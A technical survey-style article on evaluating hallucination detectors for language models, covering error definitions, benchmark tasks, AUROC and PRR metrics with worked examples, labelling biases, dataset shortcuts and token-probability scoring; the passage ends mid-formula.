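# Comparing methods for detecting hallucinated outputs of language models across tasks and model types

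## What hallucination detectors do and how they are compared

A hallucination detector assigns a truth score to an answer from a large language model (a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that writes text in reply to a prompt). The score estimates how likely the answer is to be true. If it is low, an operator can send the answer to a person, run a web search, or withhold the answer. Researchers have proposed dozens of detectors. To compare them, an evaluator runs several on the same answers and checks how well each one's scores separate true answers from false ones. The result depends on what the evaluator counts as false, which questions the model had to answer, and how much access the detectors had to the model's inner workings.

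### Hallucinations, confabulations and consistent errors

A hallucination is a false output that a model states as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of the errors models make. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

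*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as a wrong and arbitrary answer, meaning one that depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names KRAS G12D, even though its instructions are identical.

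A model may also repeat the same wrong answer every time, for example because it absorbed a common misconception in training. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish these errors from confabulations because the mechanism is different. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines them strictly. It compares the model's most probable answer with 15 randomly sampled ones, and counts an error as self-consistent only if the most probable answer is wrong and all 15 others have the same meaning as it. An error that the model repeats in 14 of the 15 samples therefore counts as inconsistent. In Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent ones stayed about as common or rose slightly. If that trend holds, self-consistent errors will make up a growing share of the errors a detector has to catch.

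Papers define these terms differently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "confabulation" for an error that persists however the question is rephrased or the sampling settings are changed, and "semantic illusion" for one that some rephrasing corrects. Under their scheme the Sotorasib error is a semantic illusion, since the model can produce the right answer. The birthday error could be a confabulation under both papers' definitions, if the model never produces the right date.

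### Why "wrong answer" is the usual definition

Most comparisons skip these distinctions and count every wrong answer as a hallucination, largely for practical reasons. Question sets come with reference answers, so each answer can be labelled with a single check. Separating confabulations from consistent errors requires repeated sampling. Many detectors rely on that same signal, so the labels would favour them. Even Farquhar and colleagues, who built their method for confabulations, tested it on whether answers were wrong, and they describe the results as a lower bound on how well it finds confabulations.

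OATML, the Oxford research group behind the paper, writes in a blog post of the same title that the word hallucination "has expanded to include almost every kind of being wrong". A set of wrong answers can mix confabulations, learned misconceptions and reasoning errors. It can also include replies such as "I don't know", which assert nothing false but fail to match the reference.

Kim and colleagues think this last group distorts the field's results. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% define the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had. Prompt wording can move a large share of errors between these two categories. Of the questions that two models first got wrong, 36% stayed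 wrong under every rephrasing without the models ever expressing doubt. When they added an instruction that invited the reply "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, and the share with some expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%.

Seven uncertainty-based detectors gave the expressed-uncertainty group the highest average hallucination score, 0.57, compared with 0.42 for confident errors. Scores varied widely between methods, so any particular detector may not show this pattern. Still, part of a detector's good result can come from questions where the model would have told the user it was uncertain if asked slightly differently.

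### Three tasks

Comparisons of detectors repeatedly use three kinds of question, which differ in what the model has to do and what the evaluator marks as an error.

Factual questions often come from TriviaQA, which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) assembled from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One question is "David Lloyd George was British Prime Minister during the reign of which monarch?", and the reference answer is King George V. Joshi and colleagues built the dataset for reading comprehension and attached documents to the questions. Detector studies usually leave the documents out so that the model must answer from what it learned in training. Farquhar and colleagues found that recent models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages. An answer counts as an error if it does not match the reference. When the reference is the title of a Wikipedia article, Joshi and colleagues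 also accept the other names Wikipedia lists for it. Newer studies often use a second language model to check whether the two answers mean the same thing.

Arithmetic is usually tested with GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). In a typical problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find how many she sold altogether. It should work out 24 for May and add it to 48 to get 72. Problems take two to eight such steps, but only the final number counts. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, scores the task by exact match, so a single slip in the last line makes a solution wrong, while one that reaches 72 by bad reasoning is marked correct. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach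 the right answer through flawed reasoning.

The third task is to write a biography. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) prompted models with "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name of each of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. They chose biographies because the statements are specific and checkable and the people range from famous to obscure.

A single label for a whole biography would be of little use. ChatGPT's biographies in that study contained about 35 facts each, and 40% of their sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. The evaluator therefore splits the text into self-contained claims and labels each one. *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman et al., 2025) includes a biography of the actor Andrew Shue, written by Llama-3-8B, that breaks into 25 claims. The claim that Shue is an American actor is true, but the claim that he played Andrew Clark in *The Breakfast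 Club* is false, because Emilio Estevez played that role.

An error in a biography is a claim that the chosen source does not support. Min and colleagues had annotators mark each relevant claim as supported or not supported by the English Wikipedia. Under this definition, a true claim can count as an error if the fact is missing from the page. In a sample of 30 claims marked unsupported, Min and colleagues found three that the annotators had mislabelled, typically for that reason.

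### What a detector can see

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36.

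The program that runs the model then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and a low temperature favours the most probable tokens. Sampling can produce different answers to the same question on different runs, as in the Sotorasib example. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers at a temperature of 1 to measure how much they varied. They drew one more at 0.1 to serve as the model's best answer, and marked that one right or wrong.

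Detectors can also use a model's hidden states, from which the model computes its probabilities. A hidden state is the long vector of numbers that represents a token at one of the model's many layers. For example, a detector can look for patterns in the hidden state of an answer's last token that separate right answers from wrong ones.

Researchers sort detectors by which of these things they need:

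- **Black-box** detectors need only text. They may ask the model for its confidence, or ask the same question several times and compare the replies.
- **Grey-box** detectors also need token probabilities.
- **White-box** detectors need the model's internal states.

Authors define "white-box" and "black-box" differently. Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis (2026), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs*, count token probabilities as white-box access. By that definition, 34 of the 50 studies they reviewed proposed black-box methods and 16 proposed white-box ones. They suspect black-box methods are more common because companies offer their most capable models only through an interface that returns text, so researchers have had to work without access to the models' internals.

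Every kind of detector can be used on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. On a closed-weight model, the options depend on what the provider makes available. Of 18 representative methods that Yaldiz and colleagues list, ten are black-box, five are grey-box and three are white-box. The three white-box methods cannot run on OpenAI's closed-weight GPT-4o-mini. Grey-box methods work only if the provider returns token probabilities, and providers can change whether they do. When Farquhar and colleagues ran their biography experiment, neither probabilities nor hidden states were available for GPT-4, so they used a version of semantic entropy (a measure of how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings) that only counts answers. They also had to drop two of their baselines. A table of results for a closed model can therefore lack the detectors that are strongest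 on open models.

### AUROC and PRR

Suppose a model answers six questions, three of them correctly, and a detector scores each answer. The correct answers get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the wrong ones get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The detector has done well, and its only mistake is that one wrong answer (0.7) scored higher than a correct one (0.4).

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher truth score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The three right and three wrong answers form nine pairs. The right answers at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all three wrong ones, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1.

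PRR (the prediction rejection ratio) starts from a use. The operator rejects the answers with the lowest scores and keeps the rest. Rejecting, as *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software toolkit, defines it, means that the system does not use the answer and passes the question to a person or a more advanced model. A good detector makes the accuracy of the remaining answers climb quickly. For the six answers the climb looks like this:

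| Answers rejected | Accuracy of the rest, this detector | Accuracy of the rest, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| 1 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 2 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 3 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| 4 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| 5 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Average | 0.753 | 0.808 |

Rejecting at random would leave accuracy at 0.50 on average, however many answers go. PRR is the detector's gain over random rejection, divided by the gain of a perfect ranking:

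PRR = (0.753 − 0.50) / (0.808 − 0.50) ≈ 0.82

Published studies compute the same ratio from areas under curves instead of these averages over six points. A PRR of zero means no better than random rejection, and a negative value means worse. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, prefer PRR because dividing by the best possible gain makes it less dependent on how many of the model's answers were right. PRR also works with graded quality scores, such as those for translations, whereas AUROC needs each answer to be labelled right or wrong.

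PRR figures from different papers may not be comparable, because some studies compute PRR only up to the point where half the answers have been rejected. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses this limit because rejecting more than half is rarely practical, and *ReDAct* (2026) uses it because heavy rejection can inflate the quality of the remaining answers. For the six answers above, averaging over only zero to three rejections lowers PRR from 0.82 to 0.61.

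The choice of cut-off can even reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose two detectors each rank three right and three wrong answers by confidence. The first detector's only mistake is to place a right answer below two wrong ones, and the second's is to place a wrong answer above two right ones. Both have an AUROC of 7/9. Over zero to five rejections, the first detector has the higher PRR, 0.68 to 0.55. Over zero to three, the second has the higher PRR, 0.61 to 0.31.

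Readers cannot tell from either number which kinds of error a detector misses. Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy on science questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.88 when all the wrong answers were inconsistent, and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, when they were all self-consistent. On a test set with both kinds, the AUROC falls between these values, depending on the proportion of each.

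### Why a good ranking still leaves a threshold to choose

AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the example would leave both unchanged, but an operator who accepts answers above 0.5 would then reject all six.

A working system needs such a threshold, and in the example every choice leads to at least one mistake. At 0.5, the system accepts one wrong answer and rejects one right answer. At 0.75, it accepts no wrong answers but still rejects one right answer. At 0.35, it accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is in the application.

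People usually set a detector's threshold by finding the cut-off that catches the desired share of wrong answers in a labelled set. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds this way for 19 detectors, using 500 labelled answers, and applied them to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. They measured the gap between the target share and the share of errors caught, averaged over all targets. For P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct, the gap with Llama-3-8B was 3.5 percentage points when the labelled answers also came from TriviaQA and 25.5 points when they came from GSM8K. For semantic entropy, the gap grew less, from 3.5 to 7.3 points. Across the two models in the study, 15 of the 19 detectors had a gap of more than 10 points in at least one setting. Setting a threshold therefore requires labelled answers to questions like those the system will be used on,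 even when the detector itself needs no training.

### The steps of a comparison

1. **Generate answers.** Put the same questions to the model with a fixed prompt and temperature. Keep one answer per question to be scored, and draw extra samples for the detectors that need them.
2. **Label the answers.** Compare each with its reference, or split a biography into claims and check each one. Decide what to do with refusals: Min and colleagues filter them out, and the judge model in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives them a label of their own.
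3. **Score them with each detector.** Every detector gets the same answers. Any that need training, or a threshold, get it from separate questions.
4. **Compute the metrics.** Report AUROC and PRR, with the cut-off used for PRR. If the detectors are meant for use, also report how they do at a threshold fixed in advance.
5. **Repeat on another task and another model.** One dataset cannot show whether a detector tracks truth in general or some regularity of that dataset. Yaldiz and colleagues ran theirs on trivia, arithmetic and biographies with one open-weight and one closed-weight model, and Farquhar and colleagues averaged their main results over 30 combinations of task and model.

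## Labelling the test answers and ruling out shortcuts

AUROC and PRR compare a detector's scores with labels marking which answers are right. Wrong labels lower the measured performance of a detector that scores those answers correctly, but inflate it when the detector makes the same mistakes as the labelling method. The choice of test data can also inflate results. For example, if the false answers in a dataset are longer than the true ones, a detector can score well by responding to length.

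### Exact match, word overlap and judge models

The simplest way to label a short answer is exact match, which counts the answer as correct only if it is identical to a reference answer, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Exact match seldom accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects correct answers that contain extra words, and chat models often reply in full sentences.

Word-overlap measures give partial credit. The most common one in this field is ROUGE-L, from a family of measures that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 to grade summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The usual score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision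 + recall). The evaluator picks a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5, and labels answers that score above it as right.

Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, give three examples of what goes wrong. The questions ask when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, what a topographic map shows, and how many episodes season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* has. With a threshold of 0.3, ROUGE-L mislabels all three answers:

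| Reference | Model's answer | Correct label | Exact match | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | right | wrong | 0.15, wrong |
| Relief | Elevation | right | wrong | 0, wrong |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | wrong | wrong | 0.50, right |

Only one of the twelve words in the *Pride and Prejudice* answer matches, so recall is 1 but precision is 1/12. The most common ROUGE error in the study was marking correct answers wrong because they were too long. Answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below the threshold, whether or not they were correct.

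One remedy is to use recall alone and require a score of 1, so that an answer passes if it contains every word of the reference in order. That labels the first and third answers correctly. But Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that a model can then pass by listing several guesses, one of which is right.

A judge model is a language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer, then labels the answer. Janiak and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, gave it four labelled examples, and had it choose between "correct", "incorrect" and "refuse". A judge can recognise a paraphrase and notice a wrong number, but a bad reference will still mislead it. Human checks may miss this problem too. Santilli and colleagues, for example, told their annotators to ignore their own knowledge and compare each answer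 only with the reference. A judge that agrees with such annotators is good at comparing texts, but the references could still be false or incomplete.

### How well the labels agree with people

Janiak and colleagues had three people label each of 200 answers that Mistral-7B gave to NQ-Open, a set of real Google search questions. They chose the sample to bring out disagreements between ROUGE and the judge. Both methods caught 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong, but only 40% of the answers ROUGE flagged were wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. Agreement with the annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.14 for ROUGE and 0.72 for the judge.

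Both methods would probably do better on ordinary answers, because one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. The sample must also have included some answers on which they agreed, although the paper's appendix implies otherwise. Both methods caught 95.7% of the wrong answers, which would be impossible if they had disagreed on every answer.

Santilli and colleagues collected four human labels for each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The human labels agreed best with those from Qwen2.5-72B, a large model used as a judge, and AlignScore, a much smaller model trained to check whether one text supports another. ROUGE-L recall came next. Some other measures showed no agreement beyond chance, because at the thresholds used they gave nearly every answer the same label. The best threshold differed between datasets and depended on how wordy the answers were, so a threshold from an earlier paper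 may be a poor choice for a new model.

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of automatic metrics. It compared metrics with existing labels on three sets of conversations about a supplied text and two sets from HaluEval, a benchmark for which ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers. It measured agreement by weighted F1, which averages the F1 for hallucinated and for sound answers in proportion to how common each is. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, averaged 0.74, and a combination of five metrics averaged 0.73. The other individual metrics averaged between 0.54 and 0.67. On HaluEval's questions, however, the judge scored 0.66, while Q², a metric that turns the answer into questions and checks them against the supplied text, scored 0.87.

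On one of the conversation datasets, a metric called UniEval consistency had an F1 of 0.74, above the judge's 0.71, even though it labelled 3,804 of 3,805 replies as hallucinations. It scored well because about 82% of the replies really were hallucinations. An evaluator should therefore check how many answers a labelling method puts in each class before trusting its agreement score. These tests also used answers based on supplied text, so they are weaker evidence of how well a judge labels trivia answers that a model gives from memory.

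Which judge model labels the data seems to matter less than whether one is used at all, at least in a related task. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) examines whether a system can tell when the documents it has retrieved are enough to answer a question. Replacing the dataset's own relevance labels with a judge model's changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of 258 comparisons, including 13 that changed direction. Swapping one judge model for another changed 25, all in significance only.

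### How labels change the scores of detectors

Janiak and colleagues scored the same detectors, including answer length, against ROUGE labels and then against the judge's labels. The table gives the average AUROC over NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD when the prompts contained no example answers. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of an answer were under the model that wrote it. EigenScore measures how widely hidden states vary across repeated answers, while eRank measures how widely they vary within one answer.

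| Detector | Mistral-7B, ROUGE | Mistral-7B, judge | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE | Llama-3.1-8B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.790 | 0.643 |
| EigenScore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.765 | 0.638 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |

When ROUGE is used to label the answers, answer length beats every detector for both models. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy is the best of the five. Its score also changes least between the two labelling methods, so it is a safer choice than EigenScore or eRank for a reader who has only ROUGE-based results.

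The paper's headline figure is a drop of "up to 45.9%", for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open. AUROC there fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which took perplexity from a useful detector to a nearly useless one. The drop is 45.9% of the lower score but only 31% of the original one.

Mistral wrote long answers, and ROUGE marked only 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers as right, while the judge marked 39.0%. Many of the answers that ROUGE marked wrong were correct but wordy, so detectors that respond to length got credit for flagging them. Janiak and colleagues confirmed this by duplicating sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information. When each sentence was repeated four times, an AUROC measured against ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

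Prompting for short answers brings the results of the two labelling methods closer together, but a large gap can remain. With five examples of brief answers in the prompt, Llama's accuracy on NQ-Open was nearly the same under both methods (28.1% and 29.2%), and perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.78 under both. For Mistral with the same examples, perplexity's AUROC still fell from 0.777 to 0.635 when the labelling method changed.

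Length is still informative under the judge's labels because wrong answers in these datasets tend to be longer. It rivals some sophisticated detectors but not the best ones. With the five examples, the average length of ten sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, above perplexity (0.635) and EigenScore (0.694) but below semantic entropy (0.732). For Llama, the standard deviation of the ten lengths reached 0.751, compared with 0.784 for perplexity. Without the examples, semantic entropy beat the best length measure by about 0.07 for Mistral and 0.08 for Llama.

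Santilli and colleagues explain mathematically why some label errors do more harm than others. Let p be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and q the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, their result simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

Suppose 10% of the answers given each label are mislabelled, so that p and q are both 0.9. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 then has a measured AUROC of 0.78, and one with a true AUROC of 0.75 has a measured AUROC of 0.70. Given enough test answers, such errors lower both scores but don't change the ranking.

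Labelling errors are more dangerous when they depend on something the detector also uses. The probability of a whole answer is a product of token probabilities, so it usually falls as the answer gets longer. A detector based on this probability gives long answers low truth scores, and ROUGE labels long answers as wrong. This shared bias raises the detector's measured AUROC, while the AUROC of other detectors stays the same or falls. Santilli and colleagues tested seven labelling methods and found that answer length alone was a competitive detector under word-overlap labels but came last under labels from judge models.

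A model that serves as both the judge and part of the detector may repeat its mistakes in both roles. Santilli and colleagues suggest that writing style might influence both a judge and a detector that relies on stated confidence, though they did not test this. Using a judge from a different model family is prudent.

### What to do with refusals

Janiak and colleagues count refusals, such as "I don't know", as hallucinations. With five examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, and these refusals made up 27% of the answers labelled as hallucinations. Without the examples, it refused 139, or about 7% of the answers labelled as hallucinations. Changing the prompt therefore changed the mix of answers the detectors had to flag.

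*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, uses GPT-4o-mini to label each reply as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. It excludes abstentions from the AUROC.

Excluding refusals can raise or lower a detector's AUROC. When refusals are counted as errors, the overall AUROC is an average of the AUROC for separating right answers from refusals and the AUROC for separating right answers from false ones, weighted by each group's share of the errors. Suppose 27% of the errors are refusals and the AUROC for false answers alone is 0.75. If the detector scores refusals below right answers 95% of the time, the overall AUROC is 0.27 × 0.95 + 0.73 × 0.75 = 0.80, so removing the refusals lowers it to 0.75. If it does so only 40% of the time, the overall AUROC is 0.66, and removing the refusals raises it to 0.75.

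Both cases are plausible. A model that says "I don't know" ten times has given ten answers with the same meaning, which semantic entropy treats as a sign of truth. But in Kim and colleagues' tests, replies that expressed uncertainty got the highest hallucination scores on average, so excluding such replies would lower many results of that kind. An evaluator can show which case applies by reporting the number of refusals and the AUROC with and without them.

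The judge also has to distinguish refusals from hallucinations. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, rejected one judge for labelling refusals and omissions as hallucinations and replaced it with two models. The first flagged suspicious answers liberally, and only 36% to 57% of its flags were correct. The second sorted the flagged answers into contradictions, unsupported additions, omissions, refusals and unclear cases, and only the first two counted as hallucinations.

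### Datasets that give the answer away

Some test sets supply one right and one hallucinated answer for each question. The evaluator feeds these answers to a model and reads its hidden states, a procedure called teacher forcing. If the hallucinated answers have a recognisable style, a detector can learn to spot that style instead of detecting whether the model is making something up.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tests for this problem with 22 detection methods, 12 open-weight models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, and six datasets. It applies all 22 methods only to Llama-3.3-70B, and tests the other models with a handful of them on two datasets. According to the paper, four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, Legal and TruthfulQA) include both the right and the hallucinated answer in the prompt. The other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, contain answers that models generated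 freely and that were labelled afterwards. RAGTruth's answers draw on supplied documents, and experts labelled them.

As a control, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that does not use the model. It represents each answer by its words, giving rare words more weight, and measures how similar the hallucinated answer is to the reference. The table compares its AUROC with those of three detectors on Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu introduced, and SAPLMA are probes (small classifiers trained on hidden states with labelled answers). SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with ten others sampled from the model.

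| Dataset | Text baseline | DRIFT | SAPLMA | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Legal | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| RAGTruth | not applicable | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The most direct evidence of a shortcut is a rerun of DRIFT on HaluEval, in which AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers instead of using HaluEval's ready-made ones. A score near 1 on the ready-made answers is therefore poor evidence that a detector will work in practice.

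On the freely generated answers, the two probes averaged 0.88 on HaluBench across the 12 models, while most detectors that train without labels scored between 0.5 and 0.7. Nearly every method scored close to chance on RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that dataset artefacts explain much of the field's reported progress.

That conclusion goes beyond the results, which don't show that the shortcut produced the high scores in other papers. Most of the established detectors they ran scored near chance on HaluEval too, so the shortcut did not help those detectors in this study.

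The text baseline is also an odd comparison because it uses the reference answer, which a real detector doesn't have. If the right answer in a dataset is the reference itself, it matches perfectly, and any hallucinated answer with different wording scores lower. The baseline can then reach 0.98 even if nobody could tell the two answers apart without the reference. A classifier that is given only the question and the answer would be a fairer test.

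HaluBench is also less clean than the paper describes. One of the paper's figures shows the text baseline scoring about 0.50 on freely generated answers, but its results table gives 0.77 on HaluBench. The probes still score about 0.14 higher than that, which suggests that they use more than word overlap.

The RAGTruth result is the least secure. *PARALLAX* reports that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57, but its table also contains a 0.39 and a 0.78, the latter for a method that measures how much hidden states vary over ten samples. Li and colleagues obtained much higher scores on the same dataset. SAPLMA scored 0.70 to 0.78 on their four main models, compared with 0.46 in *PARALLAX*. MIND, a detector that trains on hidden states without human labels, scored 0.84 on Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.51 in *PARALLAX*.

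A likely reason is that Li and colleagues had each model write its own answers. Experts labelled stored answers in RAGTruth, so Llama-3.3-70B was presumably processing text written by other models, and its hidden states need not reflect whether another model was guessing. Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini rather than experts to label the answers. Until someone runs both set-ups with the same labels, the near-chance scores are weak evidence that hidden states carry no signal on this task.

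### Sampling error

Even with perfect labels, AUROC varies with the particular questions in the test. Hanley and McNeil's formula estimates its standard error, the typical size of that variation. With A for the AUROC, m for the number of answers in the class the detector is meant to find, and n for the number in the other class:

standard error = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (mn)}

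At an AUROC of 0.8 with 500 right and 500 wrong answers, the standard error is 0.014. A 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from 0.77 to 0.83. With 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, the standard error is 0.038 and the interval runs from 0.73 to 0.87. The total is still 1,000 answers, but every comparison now depends on the same 50 errors. Accurate models make few errors, so testing a detector on them takes many more questions.

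The formula is an approximation, and when the classes are unequal in size, its result depends on which class the detector is meant to find. The figure of 0.038 treats wrong answers as the target and would be 0.025 if right answers were the target. A bootstrap avoids this choice. The evaluator draws questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, then computes AUROC. After about 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two detectors, the evaluator should compute the difference between their AUROCs in each redrawn set, because both are tested on the same questions and the sampling errors partly cancel.

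Hanley and McNeil's formula can also be used to check published results. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report a 95% interval of 0.889 to 0.938 for DRIFT's AUROC on HaluBench. Their study has 500 HaluBench answers, but they say they held out 20% of each dataset for testing, which would leave 100. The reported interval fits 500 test answers, whereas with 100 it would run from about 0.86 to 0.97. The narrow interval is sound if the other 400 scores came from cross-validation, where each probe scores only answers it wasn't trained on. If the probe was trained on those answers, both the AUROC and its interval are too optimistic.

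On RAGTruth, 100 test answers would include about 31 from the smaller class. A detector guessing at random on that sample would often score anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62, so a score of 0.57 would be indistinguishable from chance.

### Checks to run before believing a score

Answer length is the first shortcut to check. A simple baseline scores each answer by its number of tokens. For detectors that use repeated samples, the mean and standard deviation of the sample lengths can also serve as baselines. If the detector barely beats these, the next step is to compare right and wrong answers only within narrow bands of length. A detector that picks up more than length will keep most of its AUROC within those bands.

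The next step is to train a simple classifier on the words of the question and answer, without the reference or anything from inside the model, and test it on held-out questions. Both answers to a question must stay on the same side of the split. A high score means the labels can be predicted from wording alone, perhaps because hallucinated answers share a style or because the classifier can recognise tasks with high error rates in a mixed test set.

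Shuffling the labels tests the evaluation procedure. The evaluator assigns the labels to answers at random and repeats everything, including training and the choice of layers and settings. The average AUROC should be 0.5. If it is higher, information from the test set has probably leaked into those choices. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled only the test labels, 30 times, without retraining the probe. That gives an average near 0.5 for any probe, so it can't reveal a leak. Shuffling also can't show whether a probe relies on length or style, because it breaks their link with the labels too.

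The final step is to check a sample of 100 answers that the judge labelled right and 100 that it labelled wrong against a reliable source as well as the reference. If 5 of the first group and 15 of the second turn out to be mislabelled, then p is 0.95, q is 0.85, and a measured AUROC of 0.78 corresponds to a true one of about 0.85, provided the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores. Comparing the lengths and truth scores of the mislabelled answers with those of the rest tests that condition. If they differ clearly, the labels need fixing before anyone ranks the detectors.

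## Detectors based on token probabilities and repeated sampling

The detectors that need the least computation reuse the token probabilities that a model computes while writing an answer. Others need more because they put the same question to the model several times and measure how much the answers disagree. Both kinds estimate how certain the model is and treat certainty as a sign of truth, without checking outside sources, so they tend to miss errors that the model makes with confidence.

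### Scoring a single answer

The simplest score is the sequence log-probability, the sum of the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens:

log P(answer) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i given the question and the earlier tokens, and L is the number of tokens. For the three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the sum is −1.02, which is the natural logarithm of 0.36.

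This score penalises length. A 20-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.95 also has a total probability of 0.36, although the model was surer at every step. Length normalisation corrects for this by dividing the sum by L. Converted back into a probability per token, the short answer then scores 0.71 and the long one 0.95. Perplexity is the inverse of that number:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_L) / L)

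Perplexity is 1.41 for the short answer and 1.05 for the long one. Low perplexity means a high truth score. Perplexity and the mean log-probability always rank answers in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. Farquhar and colleagues note that length normalisation has had some empirical success but little theoretical justification. It amounts to assuming that a model's uncertainty does not depend on how long its answers are.

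Variation in wording is a harder problem. Even when a model puts all its probability on answers that name Paris as the capital of France, it divides that probability among phrasings such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris". Each phrasing therefore has a lower probability than the meaning they share. Dividing by length doesn't fix this, because uncertainty about phrasing still affects the score as much as uncertainty about the fact.

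Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, give the example of a model that answers "density of an object" when asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume. Only "density" answers the question, but the token "of" contributes a very large share of the measured uncertainty. To see how common this is, they removed tokens one at a time from answers by the model OPT-13B and measured how much the meaning changed. Removing most tokens changed the meaning little, yet together these tokens accounted for most of the uncertainty.

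Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, therefore replaced the equal weights of length normalisation with weights that depend on meaning:

MARS score = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × p_L^w_L, where wᵢ = 1/(2L) + uᵢ/2

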